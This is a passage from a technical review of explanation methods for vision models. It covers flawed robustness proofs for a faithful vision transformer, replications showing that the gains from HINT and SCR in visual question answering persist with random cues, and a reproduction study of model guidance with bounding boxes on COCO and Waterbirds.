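Neither the denoiser nor the transformer can increase this divergence, so adding more noise reduces how much the attention or the prediction can change.

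According to one theorem, a faithful transformer keeps the same predicted class within the distance $R$ as long as $\gamma$ does not exceed a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7, "husky" 0.2 and "lorry" 0.1. The smallest change that stops "wolf" from winning outright is a tie with "husky", at about 0.43 each. For $\alpha = 2$, the threshold is the tie's divergence from the original probabilities, 0.325. If $\gamma$ is smaller than this, the probabilities cannot reach the tie, so the prediction stays "wolf".

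Hu and colleagues also allow $\gamma$ to equal the threshold, which is the case Kurek and colleagues use as their counterexample. With $\gamma$ at 0.325, an altered picture can produce the tie, so "wolf" is no longer certain to be the predicted class. Replacing "at most" with "less than" fixes the error and makes no practical difference. The class may change at the threshold, but Kurek and colleagues slightly overstate the problem by concluding that it must. Both papers also print the two distributions in the supporting lemma in the wrong order, which gives the nearest tie in the example a divergence of only 0.244. This does not affect the result, because the definition of faithfulness covers every pair of pictures in both directions.

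The error in the other theorem is more serious. This theorem gives the amount of noise that makes a transformer faithful, so its proof needs the smallest divergence that could push too many patches out of the top $k$. Hu and colleagues instead minimize the divergence over attention vectors that keep enough of the top $k$. The original vector is one of these, and its divergence from itself is zero, so their formula cannot be the minimum they describe. Their algorithm for finding the distance within which the explanation is safe relies on the same formula, so Kurek and colleagues cannot confirm that the algorithm is correct either.

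To repair the proof, they use a result from *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021), which considers only vectors that break the requirement. Suppose four patches have attention of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the top two must stay the same. The smallest disturbance that threatens this makes the second and third patches equal. For $\alpha = 2$, the result is a divergence $m$ of about 0.020. The attention is safe as long as the noise keeps the divergence below $m$, which requires

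$$\sigma^2 > \frac{\alpha R^2}{2m}$$

In this example, $\sigma$ has to be about seven times $R$.

The repaired theorem also contains mistakes. It requires $\sigma^2$ to be at most a certain value, but the proof shows that $\sigma^2$ must be greater than that value. Taken literally, a transformer with no noise would count as faithful under the theorem. The theorem also drops the limit $\gamma$. Kurek and colleagues object that the original proof relies on an undefined property called "utility robustness", but this is evidently the definition's own condition on predictions under another name. They replaced it with the requirement that the predicted class stay the same, and so removed something the definition requires. A correct version would use the formula above with $m$ set to the smaller of $\gamma$ and the divergence that breaks the top $k$.

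Even a correct theorem would not cover the attacks in the experiments. With noise of 8/255, the guarantee of stable attention in the example covers only changes up to a distance of about one seventh of 8/255, measured over the whole picture. The attack can change each of the picture's 150,528 colour values by 8/255, which adds up to a distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times 8/255. This is about 2,700 times the guaranteed distance, and no realistic attention vector would extend the guarantee that far. The experiments are the only evidence that DDS resists attacks of this size.

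### Robustness under the name of faithfulness

Hu and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation has to be complete, covering everything relevant to the prediction, and stable. They assume that self-attention is already complete, so their formal definition requires only stability.

Kurek and colleagues object to calling the transformer faithful and would prefer to call it robust. Changlani and colleagues likewise describe the original paper as making transformers robust and "calling these robust ViTs faithful ViTs". Kurek and colleagues cite proximity, connectedness and stability as the usual criteria for faithfulness. These are not an ideal alternative, because they come from a paper on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different result. The objection holds without them, however, since a map that always marks the centre of the picture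 would satisfy the condition on attention perfectly.

The proof shows the same problem. It treats the attention step as a black box and uses only the fact that later processing cannot increase the divergence, so it would also apply to the attention of an untrained network or to a map unrelated to the prediction. Because the guarantee holds for any map, it cannot distinguish faithful maps from unfaithful ones. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* uses a definition that can distinguish them, because it requires each pixel's score to represent that pixel's influence on the model's prediction.

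The best reply follows the logic of the bull mastiff example. Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption in research on faithfulness that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. If that is true, faithfulness requires stable maps alongside stable predictions. Hu and colleagues' definition includes both, though this is only one requirement for faithfulness.

A further argument for DDS is that smoothing can improve faithfulness directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure infidelity as the average squared error when someone uses the explanation to predict how the output will respond to changes in the input:

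$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

$\Phi$ is the explanation, and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input $x$. For example, a function might be 0 for negative inputs and equal the input for positive ones. Its slope is 0 just below zero and 1 just above, so an explanation based on the slope jumps when the input barely changes. Averaging the slope over nearby inputs gives 0.5 on both sides, which makes the explanation more stable. It also makes the explanation more faithful, because for changes of +1 and −1 around zero, the original slope has an infidelity of about 0.5 and the averaged slope has 0.25.

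Too much smoothing reverses the gain. An explanation that is 0.5 everywhere is perfectly stable, but at an input of 3 its infidelity is 0.25, while the plain slope's is zero. Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is a "vacuous constant explanation", and they prove nothing in favour of unlimited stability. They find that moderate smoothing improves both stability and fidelity in most cases. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also describes a trade-off between the two properties that is common but not inevitable. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for networks with abrupt transitions, methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by in effect explaining a substitute model, which makes the maps less faithful to the original.

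Whether DDS improves faithfulness must therefore be measured, and the result depends on which model the map is supposed to explain. If an attack makes a bare transformer classify a wolf as a lorry, a faithful map of that decision should highlight whatever the attack exploited. A DDS map that still highlights the wolf may be faithful to the protected system, which receives the cleaned picture, but it misrepresents the bare transformer. The segmentation test cannot show whether a map is faithful to either model, because it compares maps with human outlines and so measures plausibility.

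The masking test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. In the original ablation, DDS lowered the area under the accuracy curve from 38.1 to 15.3 when the most relevant pixels were masked first, and raised it from 48.6 to 63.2 when the least relevant were masked first. Both changes are improvements, and Kurek and colleagues found the same trend. But the test counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the true label, so a map that marks the animal can score well even when the attacked network relied on something else.

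## Visual question answering: the gains returned with random guidance

Replications did not reproduce LICO's gains and got different scores for DDS. In visual question answering, one team reproduced almost all of the gains of two methods that train a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. Accuracy rose just as much when the team trained the network to rely on randomly chosen parts. This showed that the gains did not depend on using the relevant parts, which was the reason originally given for them.

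### Answering without looking

Visual question answering (VQA) means answering a written question about a picture, such as "What colour are the bananas?" Most systems treat it as classification, scoring each of a thousand or more candidate answers and outputting the highest-scoring one. The main experiments below use a network called UpDn (bottom-up top-down). An object detector finds 36 objects in the picture and describes each with 2,048 numbers. UpDn then uses the question to weight each object, and computes the answer scores from the weighted objects and the question.

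Ordinary training does not force the network to use the objects. Wu and Mooney (2019) point out in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that about 40% of the training questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a network can do well on them by always answering "tennis". In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) measured how well a network can guess from the question alone. It reached 43.0% accuracy on VQA v2, a standard dataset, compared with 51.6% for a similar network that also received the picture.

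Guessing works because the usual answers, or priors, are the same in the training and test data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged the questions to make a new benchmark, VQA-CP (changing priors). They grouped questions by their first few words and their answer, so "What colour is the…?" questions answered "white" were in one group and those answered "black" in another. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. White might then be the usual colour in training and black in the test, although the pictures are of the same kind. The question-only network's accuracy fell to 16.0%, and that of the best existing network they tested fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

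A model can score well on VQA-CP without grounding, the extent to which an answer rests on the relevant parts of the picture, although researchers came to treat accuracy on VQA-CP as a sign of it. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) noticed that the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. They wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions right, while an ordinarily trained UpDn got 43.0%. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so researchers had used the test set to choose the settings for almost all published methods, which makes it easy to exploit the inversion by accident.

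### HINT

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues proposed Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) in *Taking a HINT* (2019). HINT trains a model using an explanation similar to Grad-CAM, an earlier method whose development Selvaraju also led. The human guidance comes from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred picture with a question and sharpened regions until they could answer. The record of where they sharpened is a human attention map, and such maps exist for about 6% of the VQA data.

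HINT converts each map into a score for every detected object. If $E_{in}$ is the average attention inside the object's box and $E_{out}$ the average outside it, the object's human importance is

$$s = \frac{E_{in}}{E_{in} + E_{out}}$$

An object with average attention of 0.6 inside its box and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The network's own importance for object $r$ comes from a gradient:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

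Here $o$ is the score of the correct answer and $P^r_i$ are the numbers that describe the object. The sum measures how much the score would rise if all of those numbers rose slightly.

The two kinds of importance have different scales, so HINT compares only their order. It looks for pairs of objects that the network ranks differently from people, and adds up the differences in the network's importance:

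$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r',r)\,\in\,S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{task}$$

Here $S$ is the set of misranked pairs, and $\mathcal{L}_{task}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers. Suppose people rank the bananas above the market stall and the stall above the wall, but the network gives them importances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The bananas fall below the stall by 0.3 and below the wall by 0.1, so the ranking loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Training can reduce this loss by making the answer depend more on the bananas.

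Selvaraju and colleagues also tried guiding UpDn's attention weights, a simpler target than the gradients, but found no gain on VQA-CP (39.4%, against 39.5% without guidance). They think this is because later layers don't have to use what the attention selects. They also hid objects one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights, so the gradients were the more faithful explanation, though still a rough one.

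HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on VQA v2. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the network now used the regions people use and was right for the right reasons. But when they measured this directly, the rank correlation between the network's importance scores and the human ones rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Self-Critical Reasoning

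Wu and Mooney noticed that a network can rely on the right object and still give the wrong answer. When asked what a man was eating, the UpDn network relied on the banana in the image but answered "hot dog", which was a more common answer in training. Their method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), directly penalises this kind of error.

SCR begins with a set $\mathcal{I}$ of six objects that are probably relevant. The set can come from human attention maps, from explanations that people wrote for the answers, or simply from the nouns in the question and answer, which needs no extra annotation. The importance $S(a, v)$ of object $v$ for answer $a$ is a sum of gradients, as in HINT. One loss requires the most important object in the set to matter at least as much for the correct answer $a^*$ as any object outside it:

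$$\mathcal{L}_{infl} = \min_{v_i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{v_j \notin \mathcal{I}} \max\big(S(a^*, v_j) - S(a^*, v_i),\, 0\big)$$

The object that gives this minimum is $v^*$. The other loss considers up to five wrong answers, the set $\mathcal{B}$, that the network currently scores above the correct one. It discourages $v^*$ from supporting them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{crit} = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{B}} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\big)$$

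The weight $w(a)$ is small for wrong answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

For example, the correct answer might be "bathroom", and the relevant set might include a sink but not a lamp. If the lamp's importance for "bathroom" is 0.5 and the sink's is 0.3, $\mathcal{L}_{infl}$ is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the network scores "bedroom" above "bathroom", the sink's importance for "bedroom" is 0.4 and the weight is 0.5, then $\mathcal{L}_{crit}$ is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.05. Training to reduce these losses pushes the sink's importance up for "bathroom" and down for "bedroom".

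SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.5% with written explanations, 49.2% with attention maps and 48.5% with nouns alone. It lowered accuracy on VQA v2 by about a point. When Wu and Mooney varied the number of objects in the relevant set from four to ten, accuracy stayed between 48.3% and 49.2%, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the sets built from nouns produced nearly the whole gain, even though they contained only 54% to 57% of the objects in the sets built from human explanations. One would also expect this if the choice of objects hardly mattered.

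### The control with random cues

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this possibility. They first repeated the original experiments, averaging over five runs. On VQA-CP, UpDn scored 40.1%, HINT 48.2% and SCR 49.1%. The gains over UpDn, 8.1 and 9.0 points, are close to the published 7.2 and 9.8, so both results reproduced by the usual standard.

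They then changed the cues, the scores for how much each object should matter to the network. In one version they inverted the human scores, so the least relevant objects scored highest. In two others they used random scores, either drawn once or redrawn every epoch. All figures below are percent accuracy on VQA-CP. The baseline scored 84.0 on the training set and 40.1 on the test set.

| Cues | HINT, training set | HINT, test set | SCR, training set | SCR, test set |
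|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Repeating a method as published can show only whether the number comes back. The claim for HINT also contains a reason, namely that accuracy rises because the network learns where to look. If that is right, the gain should disappear once the cues no longer carry this information. Random cues remove the information and keep everything else, including the extra loss, the extra training and the questions used for it. An ordinary ablation would not settle the matter, because switching off the loss removes the information together with all the loss's side effects. With the control, HINT's gain splits into two parts:

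$$48.2 - 40.1 = \underbrace{(48.1 - 40.1)}_{\text{without information}} + \underbrace{(48.2 - 48.1)}_{\text{from human cues}} = 8.0 + 0.1$$

For SCR with fixed random cues, the same calculation gives 9.0 + 0.0. Inverted cues guard against the chance that random scores happened to favour useful objects. By contrast, random guidance hurt LICO, whose accuracy fell below the baseline when Lei and colleagues gave it random prompts instead of class names.

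The versions of each method did not differ significantly, with p-values of 0.3 or more. This doesn't prove that they are equal, but the differences were at most 0.2 points, compared with gains of 8 to 9 points. The human cues slightly changed which questions the network got right, though not how many. HINT with human cues and each of the other three versions were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of questions, while those three matched one another on 94% to 97%.

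### Forgetting the usual answer

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning the extra loss keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Such a drop would be a bad sign on most benchmarks, but it can help on VQA-CP because much of what the network no longer fits is misleading in the test.

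Suppose a network cannot tell from the picture whether the answer to certain questions is "yes" or "no". In training 70% of the answers are "no", and in the test 70% are "yes". If the network always answers "no", it gets 70% right in training and 30% in the test. If an extra loss disturbs it so much that it answers at random, it gets 50% right in both. Its test accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, although it uses the picture no better than before.

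The gains fit this account. "No" is the more common answer in the VQA-CP training set and "yes" in the test set. On yes/no questions, HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2%, and SCR to 70.3%. The published scores imply that these questions make up about 29% of the test, so they account for roughly 7 of the 8.1 points HINT gained overall and 8.5 of SCR's 9.0. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on looking at the right objects, stayed below 14% with every version.

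If forgetting is enough, a much cruder loss should work too. Shrestha and colleagues added a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether or not the answer is correct:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for such scores. $P$ is the list of predicted scores and $A$ is the list of correct ones. The term uses no cues and no gradients of the answer with respect to objects. The model scored 48.9% on the test set when the term was applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, and 48.2% when it was applied to all of them.

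It is less clear how the crude loss makes the network forget. For questions that the network cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when each score equals $y/(1+\lambda)$, where $y$ is the average correct score of that answer. With $\lambda = 1$, this halves every score but keeps their order, so the network would still answer "no". The benefit must therefore arise before the loss reaches its minimum, while training is still disturbing the weights, or from limits on what the network can represent. The experiments show that the gain does not depend on information about where to look. They support the forgetting explanation but do not test how the loss causes forgetting.

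Two results suggest that human cues may have some benefit. On questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones. Random cues did better on yes/no questions, so overall accuracy was equal. But the baseline already scored 47.2% on these other questions, and the crude loss reached 47.8% to 47.9%. On VQA v2, where the priors do not change, both methods lowered accuracy when the team trained them only on questions with cues. With HINT, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with human cues and to 59.5% with fixed random ones. SCR showed no such difference between human and random cues.

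Teney and colleagues, including Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, raise another possible cause. The questions with human attention maps happen to have answers closer to those in the test set, so extra training on them could help regardless of the cues. The team knew of no study that had examined this. This effect cannot fully explain the gains, because the crude loss also worked when applied to every training question.

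### Did the networks look in the right place?

The claim about explanations held up somewhat better than the claim about accuracy, at least for HINT. Shrestha and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the importances assigned by the network and by people on VQA-CP. It was 0.01 for the baseline, 0.10 for HINT with human cues and 0.05 to 0.06 for HINT with random cues, so HINT did bring the network's importances a little closer to people's. For SCR, it was 0.03 with human cues and 0.06 with inverted ones, so the human cues had no clear benefit.

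Of HINT's correct answers, 29.8% depended most on one of the three objects that people found most relevant, compared with 19.8% of SCR's. An object picked at random from 36 would be one of those three about 8% of the time. Both methods did better with human cues than with the other cues, but most of their correct answers still depended mainly on something else.

The crude loss gives the clearest evidence that accuracy could improve without better grounding. It matched HINT's accuracy while lowering the correlation with human importance scores to between −0.08 and −0.11, below the baseline's.

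### VisFIS: different losses, same control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and asked whether other losses could make real use of human guidance. Their method adds four goals to ordinary training. For the question about the bananas, they are:

- Sufficiency: the network should still answer correctly when it receives only the bananas.
- Uncertainty: without the bananas, it should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
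- Invariance: the importance of the stall and the wall should be close to zero.
- Alignment: the network's importances should resemble the human ones, as in HINT.

Sufficiency and uncertainty act on the network's answers, so it can't satisfy them just by changing its gradients. The team trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact object masks; GQA, which has real photographs; and VQA-HAT, the source of the human attention maps. They chose settings on separate validation data. The table gives percent accuracy on tests with changed priors.

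| | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Training with random objects hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS's gains vanish with random cues, so it passes the test that HINT and SCR failed. It also improved accuracy when the priors were the same in training and test, by 0.8 to 3.0 points over the better of the two versions without guidance. Forgetting the priors would not produce this improvement. HINT and SCR did no better than training without guidance. The VQA-HAT results leave out yes/no questions, which had supplied most of HINT and SCR's gains on VQA-CP.

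The control is somewhat unfair to VisFIS, however. With fixed random cues, the sufficiency goal trains the network to answer questions about objects it never sees, which harms it. Hiding a different random set of objects each time is a fairer comparison, and against that VisFIS gains 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI. Ying and colleagues also randomised the cues for one goal at a time. Accuracy on CLEVR-XAI fell from 43.8% to 36.7% for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty, but rose to 44.2% for invariance. Human guidance therefore gave the invariance goal no measurable benefit, even within a method that works.

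The gain in accuracy did not bring better explanations. They became less plausible on CLEVR-XAI, where the rank correlation between the network's importances and the human ones was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 with VisFIS. The results on faithfulness were mixed. Keeping only the objects ranked most important preserved the network's confidence much better than before, but removing them reduced confidence by 29.5 points instead of 47.6.

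Ying and colleagues found that, among the most faithful explanations, the network was right about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed fully with the human one and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement made practically no difference to accuracy. This is a correlation across individual questions, so it doesn't show that training for agreement causes correct answers. But it does suggest why an explanation that merely looks right is a poor training target.

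### Missing objects in the training data

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments gave these methods little chance to work. The object detector often misses or mislabels things. If it labels a cow as a horse, training the network to rely on that object teaches it something false. On GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. The usual way of choosing relevant objects, by their position in the picture, made the problem worse. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, while matching by content as well reduced this to 2.6.

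They replaced the detector's usual output with readable descriptions of each object's name, attributes and position, and used GQA's annotations to correct errors in the training data. For testing, they kept the detector's uncorrected output but singled out questions for which it contained everything relevant. On those questions, UpDn had the following accuracies in percent with changed priors:

| | Detected objects | Corrected objects, cues by position | Corrected objects, cues by content |
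|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

With corrected objects and cues, HINT gained 1.6 points and SCR gained 1.8. Before the correction, HINT had lost 1.1 points and SCR had gained 0.2. VisFIS gained 6.3 points with the correction, and even attention alignment, which Selvaraju's team had dismissed, gained 3.6. Correcting the objects and cues without any guidance added 6.6 points.

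Reich and Schultz report no control with random cues, so part of these gains could again come from regularisation. Comparing the last two columns partly makes up for this, because only the quality of the cues differs between them. Better cues added more than two points for VisFIS and attention alignment, which is good evidence that these methods use the information in the cues. They added 0.7 points for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. Differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs, which the significance tests do not cover because they resample the test questions.

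Grounding improved along with accuracy. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) had proposed a measure that runs the network three times: with all objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. On the selected questions, with relevance judged by content, the share of well-grounded answers was 17.4% without guidance, 18.6% with HINT, 18.1% with SCR and 22.3% with VisFIS.

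The improvement did not appear in every setting. With LXMERT, a transformer that handles pictures and text, HINT lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 67.7% even after the corrections, and SCR made almost no difference. On VQA-HAT, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit, perhaps because its annotations cover only 80 kinds of object. VisFIS more than doubled the share of well-grounded answers on that dataset, but accuracy stayed at about 28.6%. The corrections also depend on annotations that a working system would not have. The corrected results make it plausible that HINT and SCR can help a little under favourable conditions, but they do not support the original explanation for gains of 7 to 10 points on VQA-CP.

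### Tests that a network can pass without grounding

In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) applied the same measure to the benchmarks. They argue that a correct answer should require both looking at the right objects and reasoning properly about them, so that in an ideal test no network would answer correctly with bad grounding. But on VQA-CP, UpDn answered 36.2% of the questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14.2% correctly with good grounding. For LXMERT the figures were 39.8% and 11.3%. Three other tests with changed answer frequencies had the same problem.

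Grounding and accuracy on these tests can therefore each improve without the other. Even on an ideal test, a network could focus on the right objects and still infer the wrong answer from them.

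## Model guidance: a case that mostly reproduced

Model guidance applies the idea behind HINT to ordinary image classification. While a network learns to name the objects in a picture, an extra loss pushes its saliency maps into boxes that people have drawn around those objects. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared many versions of the technique and made ten main claims. Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them in a reproduction study of the same title and found that six held and two held in part.

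### How guidance works

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{class} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{loc}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{class}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The localisation loss $\mathcal{L}_{loc}$ measures how badly the saliency map for a class fits the boxes for that class, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A picture can contain several kinds of object, so the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. To save time, training guides the map for only one class, chosen at random from those in the picture.

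Rao and colleagues compared four localisation losses:

- The Energy loss, their own proposal, rewards the share of positive saliency that falls inside the boxes.
- The L1 loss is the average difference between the map and the boxes, so it favours a map that fills the boxes evenly and is blank elsewhere.
- The PPCE loss (per-pixel cross-entropy) penalises weak saliency inside the boxes and ignores everything outside.
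- The RRR* loss (from "right for the right reasons") penalises saliency outside the boxes and ignores everything inside.

The Energy loss rewards the same share that a standard test score, the energy-based pointing game (EPG), measures. Bartak and colleagues used the same kind of measure for LICO, with object outlines instead of boxes.

In the earlier example with four patches (snow, head, body, trees), the box would cover the head and body. One map might give the patches saliencies of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another might give them 0, 1, 0.1 and 0. Lower losses are better.

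| Map | Energy | L1 | PPCE | RRR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, head and body | −0.67 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Almost only the head | −1 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0 |

PPCE gives a better score to the map that highlights the snow, and L1 scores the two maps almost equally. The Energy loss gives the second map its best possible score, because this loss doesn't constrain what the network uses within the box.

The maps came from four methods: Grad-CAM, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and a method that works only with B-cos networks. Input-times-gradient multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the class score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the real one. This normally takes many passes, so Rao and colleagues used the X-DNN, a network design that needs only one. B-cos networks are designed so that each pixel's contribution can be read directly. All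 the main networks were versions of ResNet-50. Rao and colleagues applied guidance to maps computed at the input, at the last convolutional layer or somewhere between.

Rao and colleagues measured classification by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the network finds. They measured localisation by EPG and by intersection over union (IoU), which requires a threshold to turn the map into a yes-or-no mask. Better localisation often came with somewhat lower accuracy, so they trained each version with three values of $\lambda$ and reported every saved network that no other network beat on all the measures together.

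### Ten claims

The original experiments used two collections of everyday photographs, VOC (20 classes) and COCO (80 classes). Sauter and colleagues had the resources to use only COCO. They trained 3 of the 18 original baselines and 18 of the 480 guided networks, once each, in about 75 hours on a graphics processor. The 18 guided networks correspond to the combinations of three network types, two layers and three losses, with one value of $\lambda$ for each loss.

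| Claim | Original result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| The Energy loss gives the best trade-off between F1 and EPG | Best for every network and layer shown | Held in every configuration |
| The L1 loss gives the best trade-off between F1 and IoU | Best with few exceptions | Could not test |
| Within a box, the Energy loss favours the object over the background | Better than L1 throughout | Held |
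| B-cos networks have the best maps at the input | EPG 71.7, against 62.3 for X-DNN and 55.8 for an ordinary ResNet | Held |
| Guidance at the last layer improves localisation for all networks | Consistent gains | Held for Energy and L1, not for RRR* |
| Guidance can improve F1 and localisation together | Ordinary and X-DNN networks, by up to 1.4 points of F1 | Mostly B-cos networks instead |
| A few annotated pictures are enough | With 25 pictures, EPG up by as much as 23.0 points and F1 down by 0.3 | Held, with a less clear trend |
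| The Energy loss tolerates oversized boxes | Almost no effect from boxes up to 50% larger | Held |
| Guidance at a middle layer is faster and nearly as good | 1.7 times as fast at one layer | Not attempted |
| Boxes on 1% of pictures help when backgrounds change | See below | Held |

The reproduction study lists the L1 claim as not reproducible, but its experiments do not contradict the claim. Rao and colleagues had chosen the IoU threshold on a held-out part of the validation data and published neither the threshold nor the held-out part. The PPCE loss returned invalid numbers as soon as Sauter and colleagues ran the supplied command. They do not identify the cause, but it may be the logarithm in the loss's formula, which goes to minus infinity when a pixel inside the box has no saliency. They skipped the claim about middle layers because it was outside the paper's main scope and testing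 it would have taken too much computation.

The claim that guidance improves F1 and localisation together is the weakest of those that partly held, because different networks benefited in the two studies. Some of the original 1.4-point gain could also come from extra training and selection rather than guidance. The guided networks started from a finished baseline and trained for another 50 epochs on VOC, and the best of many saved versions was used.

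In the reproduction, the Energy loss still improved localisation when the boxes were 50% too large. But networks trained with the L1 loss did worse than the baseline on both measures when the boxes were only 25% too large.

### Birds on the wrong background

The strongest claim for guidance concerns Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset that places birds on new backgrounds. All 4,795 training pictures show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so a network that learns to recognise water instead of waterbirds will misclassify many test pictures.

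Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for a random 1% of the training pictures, about 48. They trained B-cos networks for two tasks. One was naming the bird, with a loss that pushed saliency into the box, and the other was naming the background, with a loss that pushed saliency out of it. The table gives accuracy in percent. The original figures average four runs for guided networks and two for baselines, while the reproduction has one run of each.

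| | Original: baseline | Original: Energy | Original: L1 | Reproduction: baseline | Reproduction: Energy | Reproduction: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird task, waterbirds on land | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 51.1 ± 1.9 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 52.1 |
| Bird task, all pictures | 68.7 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.1 | 69.5 ± 0.2 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Background task, waterbirds on land | 56.6 ± 2.4 | 62.8 ± 2.1 | 58.8 ± 5.0 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 57.2 |
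| Background task, all pictures | 80.1 ± 0.2 | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 82.2 ± 0.9 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 83.7 |

The Energy loss raised accuracy in all four rows of both studies. L1 did too, except in one row of the reproduction, where accuracy at naming the background for waterbirds on land fell from 59.5% to 57.2%. Sauter and colleagues nevertheless write that guided models improved on the baseline. The original gain in that row was only 2.2 points, with a spread of 5.0, so there was little to reproduce.

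Both papers call waterbirds on land the worst group, which is wrong for the bird task. The original paper's appendix shows that the B-cos baseline did worse on landbirds on water, at 37.2%. Accuracy on that group was 40.4% with the Energy loss and 37.0% with L1. The gain for the worst group was therefore about 3 points, not 13.

Comparing the two tasks also provides a check that neither team mentions. The tasks have the same answers during training, because landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, and they differ only in the direction of the guidance. The baseline's two scores for waterbirds on land therefore add up to 100%, because whenever it gets the bird wrong, it gets the background right.

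The effect of guidance depended on its direction. The original baseline assigned 43.4% of images of waterbirds on land to the waterbird/water class. With the Energy loss, the figure rose to 56.1% when guidance favoured the bird and fell to 37.2% when it favoured the background. In the reproduction, the baseline was 40.5%, and the corresponding figures were 55.0% and 36.9%. Neither team used random boxes, the control that overturned the original explanation for HINT and SCR. But the opposite shifts are good evidence that these networks used the information in the boxes, because direction should not matter if guidance merely disturbed training.

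The same check fails for an ordinary ResNet-50 with the Energy loss at the input. Its baseline figure of 53.7% fell to about 48% with guidance in either direction. Guiding the same network at its last layer gave 60.7% in one direction and 43.5% in the other. So whether guidance changes what a network relies on depends on where in the network it is applied.

### What the extensions found

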